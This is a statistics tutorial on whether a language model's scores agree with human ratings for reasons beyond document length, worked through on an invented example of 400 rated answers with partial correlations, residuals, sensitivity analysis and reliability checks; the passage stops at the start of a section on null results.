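# Testing whether a model's score predicts human judgements or only tracks document length

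## What it means for a model's score to stand in for human judgement

Automated scoring uses a model to give documents, such as school essays, legal texts, translations or a chatbot's answers, the marks that people would otherwise give. The model is now often a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, which researchers can prompt to act as a marker. Human marking is slow and expensive, so researchers usually collect human marks for a sample, check that the model's marks agree with them, and use the model to mark the rest. They usually measure agreement by correlation. But people and models both often give long documents high marks, so a model that does little more than track length can pass this check.

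Suppose a language model and a person each rate the same 400 answers from 1 to 10, and their ratings correlate at 0.60. The number of words in each answer also correlates with the person's ratings at 0.60. Word counts are easy to compute, but they don't measure what is in the answers. The model's ratings may reflect much that word count misses, or nothing beyond length, and we can't tell which from these two correlations alone.

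The score, S, is the number the model assigns, and the human label, Y, is the person's rating. Length, L, is the number of words here; other studies count characters, or tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Both ratings should capture the same thing, which measurement theorists call the construct. In this example, it is the quality of the answer, Q. Most of the difficulty arises because nobody observes Q directly.

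### Correlation, variance explained and regression

A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two columns of numbers follow a straight line. To compute it, take each answer's distance from the average in each column, divide by that column's standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average), multiply the two results, and average the products over all the answers:

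r = average of [(S − mean of S) / SD of S] × [(Y − mean of Y) / SD of Y]

If answers above average in one column tend to be above average in the other, most of the products are positive and so is r. An r of 1 means every answer falls on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. The example's r of 0.60 is ordinary for this kind of work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found correlations between model and expert ratings from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69.

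Regression predicts one column from another by finding the line with the smallest total squared error. Suppose the human ratings average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the answers average 250 words with a standard deviation of 100. The slope is r times the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.60 × 1.5 / 100, or 0.009 points per word. An answer of 350 words then has a predicted rating of 6.9.

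The size of the errors in those predictions gives the other common summary. The variance of the human ratings, which is their standard deviation squared, is 2.25, and the variance of the errors is 1.44. The line therefore accounts for 0.81 of the 2.25, or 36%, which is r squared. Statisticians call this the variance explained. The name is a little unfortunate because the calculation doesn't establish causes. Word count "explains" 36% of the variance in the ratings whether or not the rater cared about length.

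A regression can also use both score and length as predictors. The coefficient on the score then describes how labels differ between answers of equal length but different scores. This is called controlling for length.

A rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on order, but not whether their level and spacing match. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of the negativity of political advertisements with a scale built from human judgements. Without worked examples in the prompt, two of the models ordered the advertisements almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.89. But the typical error of one was more than twice that of the other, 0.29 against 0.13. The model with the larger error tended to bunch its ratings on a couple of values.

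The other omission is the relation between score and length. If score and length each correlate with human judgement at 0.60, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.00. A correlation of 1.00 would mean the score is the word count on a different scale, while −0.28 would mean longer answers tend to get slightly lower scores.

### Four causal pictures

If the model and the person rate separately, neither rating causes the other, so any correlation that isn't due to chance must come from something that affects both. A causal diagram shows this with arrows from causes to effects, and four simple diagrams cover most of the disagreements.

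| What the two ratings share | Chain of causes | Place of length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A response to quality | Q → S and Q → Y, with Q → L on the side | By-product |
| A response to length | L → S and L → Y | Confounder |
| A response to length that quality produced | Q → L, then L → S and L → Y | Mediator |
| Another habit, such as a liking for detail (D) | D → S and D → Y, with D → L on the side | By-product |

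Human and model ratings may both respond to quality, and better answers may also tend to be longer, perhaps because people who know more have more to write. Length then correlates with the human rating without affecting either rating. Most users of automated scores hope this is the case, and some results are at least compatible with it. *Play Favorites* (2025) examined judge models, which are language models prompted to rate or compare texts, and found that their ratings rose with length. The association effectively disappeared once the regression included human reference scores. This is good evidence against a length bias found only in the judge models. It is weaker evidence that quality explains the ratings, because human raters and models that rewarded length equally would produce much the same result.

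Length may instead act on both ratings directly. If the human rater and the model both favour long answers, their ratings will agree for that reason. Length is then a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. (Quality in the previous picture also fits this definition, but analysts generally reserve the word for a common cause they want to remove.) The model's preference for length may be stronger or weaker than the rater's. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, modelled the ratings of six judge models as a shared human preference plus deviations linked to features of the text. On both of their data sets, all six judges marked longer responses lower than the human ratings would imply. The researchers describe these estimates as associations, not causal effects, but the result is evidence against assuming that a bias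 towards length always comes from the model.

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. In the mediator picture, quality affects length, which in turn affects both ratings. A student who understands a proof writes out more of its steps, and both markers give the longer answer a higher mark. Watson, Glass and Petito (2025), in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, give an example from medicine in which low birth weight may affect adult body mass, which in turn affects inflammation. An analyst who adjusts for body mass removes part of the effect of birth weight, and adjusting for length can likewise remove part of the effect of quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) uses a version of this idea in its definitions, splitting the quality of a response into "desirability", which does not depend on length, and "information mass",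 which does. On that view, a longer answer's advantage is partly deserved. Taken strictly, however, the chain in the table has both ratings responding to length itself, so padding would raise them as readily as extra steps in a proof.

In the last picture, raters and model share some other habit that correlates with length. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, with preferences from 102 researchers and four judge models. Length had no significant effect on the researchers' choices, but they favoured answers with content that the rival answer lacked. One standard deviation more of such content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points, and the effect on the judge models was much stronger. Both groups also favoured answers that drew on a wider range of sources, by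 1.8 points for the researchers and 5.2 to 7.5 for the judges, even though the judges had no access to the sources. Whether a preference for extra content is a habit or good judgement depends on what the ratings are for, and when rating summaries it could easily be a fault.

The confounder and mediator pictures differ only in whether quality affects length. The quality and detail pictures have the same shape but a different unobserved cause at the top. So the columns S, Y and L can at best show which pair is right, and we can't use those columns alone to tell apart the two pictures within a pair.

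If length is the only link between the model's score (S) and the human ratings (Y), and its effects are linear, the correlation of S with Y must equal the correlation of S with length (L) times the correlation of L with Y. In the example, S and Y correlate at 0.60, and so do L and Y. This gives 0.60 = r × 0.60, so r, the correlation of S with L, must be 1, and the score must be a linear function of word count. If r is clearly less than 1, something besides length is contributing to the agreement. It might be quality, or it might be detail that raises both the score and the human ratings.

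*Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) illustrates the general problem using four simulated data sets with different causal structures. In each one, an outcome rises by 1 for every unit of an exposure, and the exposure correlates at 0.70 with a third variable. Where the third variable is a confounder, adjusting for it cuts the slope from 1 to 0.50, which is the true effect. Where it is a mediator, adjusting cuts the slope from 1 to 0, which is correct for the part of the effect that bypasses the mediator but wrong for the total effect, which is still 1. The statistical summaries can't be used to tell which case applies.

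They advise asking which variable came first, since a confounder must precede the exposure and a mediator must follow it. This helps less with documents than with patients, because a writer determines an answer's quality and length at the same time.

### Three things "the score can be trusted" may mean

People who say that a score is trustworthy may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

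The most modest claim is that the score predicts human labels on documents like those already tested. The evidence for it is the correlation and typical error size on a fresh sample of labelled documents from the same source. Why the score predicts the labels doesn't matter for this claim, so even a score that is only a word count can meet the standard. That may be fine for someone who only needs a rough guess at what the raters would have given. But the claim is limited to similar documents. If the next exam caps every answer at 200 words and everyone writes up to the cap, length stops varying and a score that depended on it stops predicting the labels.

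A score that predicts human labels is only as good as those labels. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted correlation with human judgement as the main test of judge models without asking which aspect of that judgement the models were matching. In one of their examples, a widely used set of human ratings, the original raters judged the fluency of summaries by comparing five at once on a five-point scale. Later studies gave judge models other definitions of fluency, or none, and scales that ran from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100. Human judgements are also not always right when a model disagrees with them. Licht and colleagues took pairs of texts that a model and the human reference scale had ordered very differently and showed them to four new annotators, including two of the study's authors. The annotators agreed with the model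 in the vast majority of cases.

A stronger claim is that the score carries information beyond length. Testing this means comparing predictions from length alone with predictions from length and score together. In the example, length alone explains 36% of the variance in the labels. If the score only measures length, adding it leaves the figure at 36%. If score and length are unrelated, the two together explain 72%. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes a similar comparison, between the plain correlation of human and judge ratings and the correlation after controlling for length in characters. It calls this a robustness check, not a causal analysis. That seems right, because a score can fail the test when quality affects the labels through length, as in the mediator picture, and can pass because it rises with detail, as the raters' judgements do.

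The strongest claim is that the score responds to the quality itself. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, defines a test as valid if the attribute it measures exists and variation in that attribute causes variation in the result. Correlations across existing documents are poor evidence of this, and deliberately changing the documents gives better evidence. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and 25 pairs in which one answer had been cut short. Llama 3.3-70B favoured the padded answer by 44 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the original by 12. On the truncated pairs, all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Preferring the longer answer can therefore be wrong for padded pairs and right for truncated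 ones, so interpreting that preference requires knowing how the pairs were made.

A judge must respond to changes in substance as well as ignore padding, since one that returned the same verdict for every document would ignore padding perfectly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for both properties in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* by editing scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording or format, while others made the claim say more than its evidence supported. Human annotators decided which edits were of which kind. On average, seven judge models kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered.

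If raters reward length and a model does not, the model may measure quality better but correlate less well with the raters' labels. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular set of chatbot comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. They could not establish whether those voters were largely choosing by length.

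These experiments also require changing length and nothing else, which proved difficult. Chen and colleagues planned two kinds of harmless edit that made a sentence longer, but had to drop both because their annotators could not agree that the meaning had stayed the same. Some of the padding used phrases like "as is well known", which look like filler but add a new claim.

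## Holding length fixed: controls and residuals on one set of numbers

The example of 400 rated answers didn't include the correlation between the model's score and answer length. Suppose it is 0.80. Score and label still correlate at 0.60, and so do length and label. Suppose also that the model's scores have the same average (6 points) and standard deviation (1.5 points) as the human ratings, and that the answers still average 250 words with a standard deviation of 100.

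If the score and the label were related only through length, they would correlate at 0.48, the product of their correlations with length (0.80 × 0.60). They actually correlate at 0.60, and the extra 0.12 is the evidence that the score does more than track length. Analysts can report this excess as a correlation, a share of variance or a regression coefficient, and its apparent size depends on which they choose.

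### Partial correlation and added variance

A residual is what is left of a variable after subtracting the part that length predicts. The partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals of the score and the residuals of the label, and it follows from the three ordinary correlations:

partial r = (r_SY − r_SL × r_YL) / √[(1 − r_SL²) × (1 − r_YL²)]

= (0.60 − 0.48) / √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25

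The numerator is the extra 0.12. The denominator adjusts for how little variance remains after controlling for length, which is 36% of the score's and 64% of the label's.

To get a margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation to a scale where its sampling error is roughly normal, using z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]. Here z is 0.255, with a standard error of 1/√(400 − 4), or 0.050. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.34. The interval excludes zero, so chance in the choice of answers is a poor explanation for the correlation that remains after controlling for length.

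Added variance puts the same result in terms of prediction. Length alone explains 36% of the variance in the labels. For length and score together, the share is

(0.60² + 0.60² − 2 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.144 / 0.36 = 40%

so the score adds 4 percentage points. Those 4 points are 6.25% of the 64 that length left unexplained, and 6.25% is 0.25 squared. A partial correlation of 0.25 sounds more impressive than 4 points of variance, but they are the same finding. In rating points, the standard deviation of the prediction errors falls from 1.20 to 1.16. Someone who already has the word counts and only wants to guess the human ratings gains very little from the score.

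Length and score correlate equally well with the labels in these data, so reversing their order gives the same result. The score alone explains 36%, and adding length brings that to 40%. Either variable can account for 32 of those 40 points. The regression gives no reason to credit them to one or the other, so we can't treat the 4 points as the score's true contribution.

For labels that take only two values, such as right and wrong, a common substitute for variance explained is McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares how probable the observed labels are under the fitted model and under a model with no predictors. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used it in *Beyond Confidence* to test whether language models' ratings of their own work help predict their failures. Adding a language model's rating of its effort to its stated confidence raised the pseudo-R² by up to 0.14. The same calculation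 works with length as the baseline, but a gain in pseudo-R² isn't comparable to a gain of the same size in variance explained.

### Two routes to one coefficient, and a wrong turning

With both score and length as predictors, the regression on the invented data gives

predicted label = 2.75 + 0.33 × score + 0.005 × words

Among answers of equal length, a model score one point higher is associated with a human rating a third of a point higher. When the regression leaves out length, the associated increase in the human rating is 0.60 points.

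The other way to control for length is to work with residuals. The model rated one 350-word answer 8.2, and the person rated it 7.4. From length alone, the regression lines predict a score of 7.2 and a label of 6.9, so the residuals are +1.0 and +0.5. Regressing the label residuals on the score residuals for all 400 answers again gives a slope of 0.33.

The agreement is exact and does not depend on these numbers. It follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved a version in 1933, when economists disagreed about whether to remove the time trend from each data series first or include a trend in the regression. They showed that both methods give the same coefficient. This is because the score's residuals are uncorrelated with length by construction, so removing the part of the label that length predicts does not change the slope.

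It follows that the score is the variable that needs residualising. Removing length from the label and leaving the score alone gives a different answer:

| Final regression | Coefficient on the score | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label on score, ignoring length | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Label on score and length | 0.33 | 0.25 (partial) |
| Label residual on score residual | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Raw label on score residual | 0.33 | 0.20 |
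| Label residual on raw score | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The last row removes length from the human ratings but not from the model's score. This mistake is easy to make because the test is often thought of as checking whether the model predicts what is left of the ratings once length is removed. Length still explains 64% of the variance in the raw score, and that part can't help predict ratings from which length has been removed, so the slope falls from 0.12 / 0.36 to 0.12 / 1. In general, the mistake multiplies the coefficient by 1 − r_SL², where r_SL is the correlation between score and length. At a correlation of 0.30 the coefficient is 9% too small, which hardly matters, but at 0.80 it is 64% too small. The error is therefore largest for the scores that most need the test, and it can make a useful score seem to track only length.

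Ecologists met this problem when they adjusted animals' measurements for body size. *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001) reported that 8% of 1999 papers in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* and 2% in *Ecology* compared groups by analysing residuals as if they were data. Freckleton (2002), in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*, showed that regressing residuals gives biased estimates when the predictors correlate with each other, while ordinary multiple regression does not. The bias is not always towards zero. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024), in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, discuss comparisons between groups, which here might be the answers of two chatbots. If the analyst estimates the effect of length within each group and pools the results, a test on the residuals produces too many false positives. If the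 analyst estimates it from the whole sample, the test is too conservative.

Residualising a predictor raises a different problem. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, examined how researchers who study language and the mind replace one of two correlated predictors with its residuals. If an analyst replaces the score with its residuals and keeps length in the regression, the score's coefficient stays at 0.33, but length's coefficient rises from 0.005 to 0.009 points per word because the regression now attributes everything the two predictors share to length. The new coefficient correctly describes length alone, but it no longer describes the difference length makes among answers with equal scores.

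### What to look for in a plot of residuals

All of these figures rest on the assumption that length has a linear effect. The quickest way to check this is to plot the residuals against length. Plotting label residuals against score residuals shows which answers produce the slope of 0.33.

If an extra hundred words helps a short answer more than a long one, a straight line predicts ratings that are too high for very short and very long answers and too low in between. The residuals then form an arch, mostly negative at both ends and positive in the middle. When the score and the label both have this arch, their residuals rise and fall together, and the partial correlation counts it as agreement beyond length.

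If the residuals spread unevenly, their plot may look like a fan. Raters may agree about short answers and differ widely about long ones, which makes the usual margin of error unreliable. Standard errors that allow for unequal spread are a routine fix. The fan may also mean that the score works better at some lengths than at others. A partial correlation of 0.25 could come from about 0.45 among the shorter answers and 0.05 among the longer ones, which matters to anyone planning to use the score on long documents.

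A few very long documents can inflate the partial correlation. Suppose we add a 1,250-word answer that both the model and the person rate 10 out of 10. The straight lines predict a score of 18 and a label of 15, which are above the top of the scale, so the residuals are −8 and −5. Because both residuals are large and negative, this answer looks like strong evidence of agreement. Refitting with it included raises the partial correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, even though the model and the person merely gave the highest rating available. Analysts should at least report the result with and without such documents.

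That example also shows a weakness of ordinary regression, which can predict ratings outside the scale. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends ordered logistic regression for grades from 1 to 10. This method treats each grade as a range on an unobserved continuous scale and estimates the boundaries between grades, so it never predicts an impossible grade such as 18. Response length is included as another predictor, as before.

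### Raw length, log length, curves and bands

Putting the raw word count in the regression assumes that every extra word has the same effect. Taking its logarithm assumes that every doubling has the same effect, so going from 100 to 200 words matters as much as going from 400 to 800. Taking logs makes sense because the effect of length levels off as documents get longer. Analysts sometimes do it because word counts are skewed, but that is a weaker reason, since regression doesn't require predictors to follow a normal distribution, as Yu and colleagues point out.

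Controlling for raw word count instead of log length can change the result. Suppose the lengths follow a lognormal distribution, which is a typical skew, and both ratings rise linearly with log length. Raw word count then explains about 93% of the variance in log length. The partial correlation is 0.25 when we control for raw word count and 0.19 when we control for log length. About a quarter of the apparent agreement beyond length therefore came from wrongly assuming that ratings rise linearly with raw word count.

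Neither version works well when raters like medium-length answers best. If ratings rise and then fall with length, their correlation with length may be near zero, and a straight-line control removes almost nothing. Yu and colleagues give body mass index and mortality as a real example of a curved relationship, with the lowest risk in the middle. They suggest polynomials or splines, which are short curves joined smoothly end to end, so that the data determine the shape. A spline adds only a few coefficients, which is few for 400 documents, though one with too many bends will start fitting noise. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem still applies, because each piece of the curve is another column in the regression.

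Comparing documents within bands of similar length avoids choosing a curve and is easy to explain, but wide bands only partly remove the effect of length. Even among answers of 200 to 300 words, longer ones tend to get higher marks from both raters. If lengths follow a bell curve, the relations are straight lines, and controlling exactly for length gives a correlation of 0.25, then splitting the answers into a shorter and a longer half leaves a correlation of 0.44. Four equal bands leave 0.34, and ten leave 0.28. Yu and colleagues describe banding as adding measurement error to a variable that had none.

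Matching means pairing each document with another of nearly the same length. If the lengths are close enough, the comparison doesn't depend on the shape of the length effect. But documents without a partner are dropped, and these are usually the longest, so the result applies mainly to documents of ordinary length.

A spline for length is probably the best default with a few hundred documents, with results for raw and log length reported beside it. It helps to choose the default before seeing the results, because an analyst who tries all the options could otherwise pick the one that makes the score look most predictive.

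### When word count is a poor measure of the real nuisance

Even a perfect curve controls only for word count. People who worry about length bias often have something slightly different in mind, such as verbosity, which is using many words to convey little. Two 300-word answers can differ greatly in verbosity, and controlling for word count doesn't remove that difference.

Suppose verbosity is the only thing that score and label share, and that word count captures 80% of its variance. This means that word count and verbosity correlate at √0.80, or 0.89. Let verbosity correlate at 0.89 with the score as well, and at 0.67 with the label. Multiplying along each path gives:

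- score and length: 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.80
- length and label: 0.89 × 0.67 = 0.60
- score and label: 0.89 × 0.67 = 0.60

These are the three correlations in the invented data. The partial correlation of 0.25, its interval and the 4 points of added variance all follow from them, so a score with no signal would produce the same results. The score and the word count are two noisy measures of the same nuisance variable, and each picks up some of what the other misses.

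Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with 120 simulated summer days on which heat raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49, and controlling for recorded temperature removed the link. They then controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, but only 40% of the variance in those ratings reflected the real temperature. The partial correlation was now 0.33 and statistically significant. In 10,000 repeats, the false link appeared 92% of the time.

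The false-positive rate climbs towards 100% as the sample grows, because more data gives a more precise estimate of the leftover confounding. With 4,000 answers instead of 400, the interval around 0.25 would narrow to between 0.22 and 0.28, and verbosity would still account for all of the 0.25.

Finding that score and length are both significant doesn't show that they contribute separately either. Westfall and Yarkoni considered two measures of a single trait, each with 80% of its variance due to the trait, where the trait correlates at 0.50 with the outcome. With 300 observations, a researcher using regression would wrongly conclude more than 65% of the time that the two measures make separate contributions. They found signs of the same error in data from 604 people who had taken two personality tests. In ordinary regressions, the two tests' measures of extraversion, supposedly the same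 trait, repeatedly appeared to predict behaviour independently. They almost never did in a model that allowed for measurement error.

Their remedy is structural equation modelling, which treats the measured columns as noisy readings of unobserved variables. It works best with several measures of the nuisance, because how closely they agree indicates how noisy each one is. Suitable measures are hard to find for documents, because counts of words, sentences and tokens all miss padding in the same way. These counts would agree almost perfectly, making word count look like a much better measure of verbosity than it is.

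With only one measure, Westfall and Yarkoni advise refitting the model under a range of assumptions about its quality. For the invented data this means dividing the 0.48 in the partial correlation formula, and the squared correlations with length, by the share of verbosity's variance that word count captures:

| Share of verbosity captured by word count | Coefficient on the score | Partial correlation |
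| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 85% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 75% | −0.27 | −0.14 |

The table is based on the assumption that the other causes of document length have no separate link to the score or the label. Under that assumption, the finding holds only if word count captures well over 80% of verbosity, which seems a lot to expect if verbosity means padding.

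The correction also makes the estimate less precise. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a control that overlapped heavily with the predictor of interest, and calculated how many observations a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2. It needed about 200 if the control was measured perfectly, 400 if 20% of the control's variance was measurement error, and 2,300 if 60% was. So 400 documents may be plenty for the simple regression but too few for the corrected one.

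This doesn't show that the score is worthless. If we replace "verbosity" with "quality", the arithmetic stays the same, but the whole correlation of 0.60 is then genuine, and controlling for length still cuts it to 0.25.

### How strong an unmeasured nuisance would have to be

Verbosity captured at exactly 80% is only one way to explain the result away. More generally, sensitivity analysis calculates how strongly any unmeasured variable would have to be related to both the score and the label to reduce the coefficient of 0.33 to zero.

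*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) starts from the standard formula for omitted variable bias, the error in a coefficient that comes from leaving a variable out, and describes this bias as the variable's "impact" times its "imbalance". In the verbosity example, the impact is 0.67, because the label rises by 0.67 standard deviations for each standard deviation of verbosity when score and length stay fixed. The imbalance is 0.50, because among answers of equal length, those one standard deviation higher in score are 0.50 standard deviations higher in verbosity. The product is 0.33, which is the score's whole coefficient. The formula applies here even though the model's score doesn't cause the human rating, because it holds whether or not the regression has a causal meaning.

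Few people have a feel for whether an impact of 0.67 is plausible. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore restate the formula in shares of leftover variance and condense it into one number, the robustness value:

RV = ½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f² = partial r² / (1 − partial r²)

With a partial correlation of 0.25, f² is 0.067 and the robustness value is about 0.23. A nuisance variable would reduce the coefficient to zero if it explained 23% of the score variance left after length and 23% of the label variance left after length and score, but not if it explained less than 23% of each. If it explained 10% of each, the coefficient would fall from 0.33 to 0.20, and at about 15% the result would no longer be statistically significant.

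A nuisance variable can also account for the whole partial correlation when it is strongly related to either the score or the label and only weakly related to the other. In the example, verbosity explains 44% of the leftover variance in the score but only 8% in the label, which is just enough. If a nuisance variable explained all the leftover variance in the label, it would need to explain only 6.25% of the leftover variance in the score, which equals the squared partial correlation.

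Whether 23% is reassuring depends on what else is known about the documents. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the unmeasured variable with a measured one. Their example is a survey in Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes to peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. The attackers had singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was arguably the strongest influence on who came to harm within a village. An unmeasured variable as strong as gender would still leave 77% of the estimate, and one three times as strong would leave 32%.

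For model scores, the benchmark might be spelling errors, headings or range of vocabulary. It is harder to argue that any of these is the strongest influence on a language model's rating, so the benchmark will usually be less convincing than gender was in the Darfur example.

The comparison also needs care when the measured controls correlate with the missing variable, as word count does with verbosity. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that earlier methods of sensitivity analysis can give wrong conclusions about robustness in this situation. The robustness value concerns only the part of verbosity that word count doesn't predict. In the example, verbosity as a whole explains 80% of the score's variance, but the relevant figure is the 44% it explains of the variance left after controlling for length.

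A direct measure of verbosity, the suspected nuisance variable, would do more to answer the question than a larger sample. Annotators could, for instance, rate how much of each answer is padding, and the regression could include that rating alongside word count. The rating would also be noisy, but it would capture some of the verbosity that word count can't.

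## Checking how much of the score is left once length is removed

Each control added to a regression removes some of the score's variance, so controlling for a rating of padding as well as word count would leave less than controlling for word count alone. If hardly any variance remains, the regression can't show much about whether the score predicts human judgements. In a first-stage variance check, the analyst regresses the score on length and reports 1 − R², the share of the score's variance that length doesn't explain. This check doesn't require human labels, so it can be done before the expensive work of collecting them.

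In the invented data, score and length correlate at 0.80, so removing length leaves 36% of the score's variance and reduces the standard deviation from 1.5 points to 0.9. If the correlation were 0.95, less than 10% of the variance would remain, and the standard deviation would be about half a point.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) includes such a check on five judge models that scored answers for creativity. The logarithm of length explained 43% of the variance in Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores, 36% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, 29% in GPT-5's, and about 13% in those of Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This left at least 57% of the variance in each judge's scores, which is plenty for a further test. Because the share explained by length varies between judges, a set of documents that is adequate for testing one model's score may be poor for testing another's.

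The check should model length the same way the later analysis does. If the later analysis uses a spline, a check with a straight line can overstate how much of the score will be left, because a spline explains at least as much of the score as a straight line does.

### What the lost variance costs

The standard error of a slope is roughly the standard deviation of the prediction errors, divided by the standard deviation of the predictor (here the score's residual) and by the square root of the number of documents. Removing length multiplies the predictor's standard deviation by √(1 − R²). Compared with a score unrelated to length, and with equally large prediction errors, the standard error therefore grows by a factor of

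1 / √(1 − R²)

This is 1 / √0.36, or 1.7, in the invented data, and 1 / √0.0975, or 3.2, when score and length correlate at 0.95.

The square of this factor is the variance inflation factor, which is how many times as many documents are needed to get the same precision as when score and length are uncorrelated. A test that needs 400 documents when they are uncorrelated needs about 1,100 at a correlation of 0.80 and about 4,100 at 0.95.

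In the invented data, the coefficient of 0.33 has a standard error of 0.065 and a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.46. If the correlation between score and length is raised to 0.95 while their correlations with the label stay at 0.60, the coefficient falls only slightly, to 0.31, but the interval widens to 0.06 to 0.56.

By convention, a variance inflation factor above 5 deserves attention and one above 10 is a problem. *Persuasion Index* (2026) calculated the factor for 15 scores that describe arguments, regressing each score on the other 14. The style score, which includes length, had a factor of 27.4. Less than 4% of its variance was independent of the other scores, which made the standard error of its coefficient about five times as large as it would be with no overlap. The median factor was 3.41, and the paper concludes that most of the scores carry largely independent variance. That seems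 to overstate their independence, since a factor of 3.41 means that the other scores explain 71% of a score's variance. The conventional cut-offs also ignore sample size, although a factor of 3 can make estimates from 50 documents too imprecise to use and a factor of 10 may matter little with 100,000.

### How much of the remainder is noise

A judge model may give the same document different scores on different runs. Reliability is the share of the score's variance that would recur on a new run. Word counts do recur exactly, so length can't predict the run-to-run noise. Removing length takes out only reliable variance and leaves all the noise behind, which gives

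reliable share of the residual = (reliability − R²) / (1 − R²)

Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006) give the same formula for psychological scales in *The Perils of Partialling*. With a reliability of 0.95, noise makes up 5% of the score's variance. In the invented data, 36% of the variance remains after length is removed, and 31 of those 36 percentage points are reliable, or 86%. If the score's correlation with length were 0.95, only 4.75 of the remaining 9.75 points would be reliable, or 49%.

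| Reliability of the score | Reliable share of residual, score–length correlation 0.80 | Reliable share of residual, score–length correlation 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 94% | 79% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 49% |
| 0.90 | 72% | impossible |
| 0.80 | 44% | impossible |
| 0.70 | 17% | impossible |

The impossible entries occur because length can't explain more of a score's variance than the part that repeats when the documents are scored again. If the formula gives a negative number, the reliability figure probably comes from different documents or measures something else.

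Published reliabilities for judge models vary widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 three times at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The reliability was 0.977, and 94% of the scores were identical on all three runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured agreement between repeated runs on MT-Bench, using a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.265 for Llama 3.1. If we read 0.507 as a reliability, the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's score and word count could not exceed 0.71.

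Scores can also look repeatable across a mixed collection but be much less repeatable among similar documents, which is the comparison that matters after controlling for length. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) used a judge model to score eight attempts at reproducing each of 39 tables, scoring every attempt three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the attempts, but the same attempt, or the same set of tied attempts, scored highest every time for only 41% of the tables.

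Some reliability statistics, such as measures of internal consistency, don't belong in the formula. They measure how far the separate items in a marking scheme rise and fall together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports an internal consistency of 0.52 both for Claude Haiku 4.5's yes-or-no verdicts and for reference verdicts with no scoring error. A marker who makes no errors has a reliability of 1, so the 0.52 mostly reflects the set of responses.

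Repeating an identical request is also a narrow test of reliability. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) had two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, rate how much AI could help with 3,666 work tasks, and their ratings correlated at 0.76. Using 0.76 as the reliability in the invented data cuts the reliable share of the residual from 86% to 33%. The higher figure, from repeated runs, is enough for a claim about one model with one prompt. The lower figure is right if the score is supposed to measure a quality that any competent judge would recognise, because a particular model's quirks then count as error too.

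A reliable residual may still measure something different from the original score. For example, a consistent tendency to score documents with headings higher would recur on every run. Lynam and colleagues studied this problem in 696 prison inmates, using a psychopathy checklist with two parts, one for callous personality traits and one for an antisocial way of life. They removed the variance each part shared with the other, then compared its correlations with other personality measures before and after. The pattern of correlations barely changed for the antisocial part, with a similarity of 0.98, but the similarity for the callous part was only 0.20, and some of that part's correlations changed direction. They recommend reporting the raw and partial correlations together, and wording any conclusion from the partial ones as a claim about the residual.

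### Reading a null result

A null result here means the score's coefficient is not significantly different from zero once the regression includes length. How strongly this suggests that the score only tracked length depends on how likely the study was to detect a real signal.

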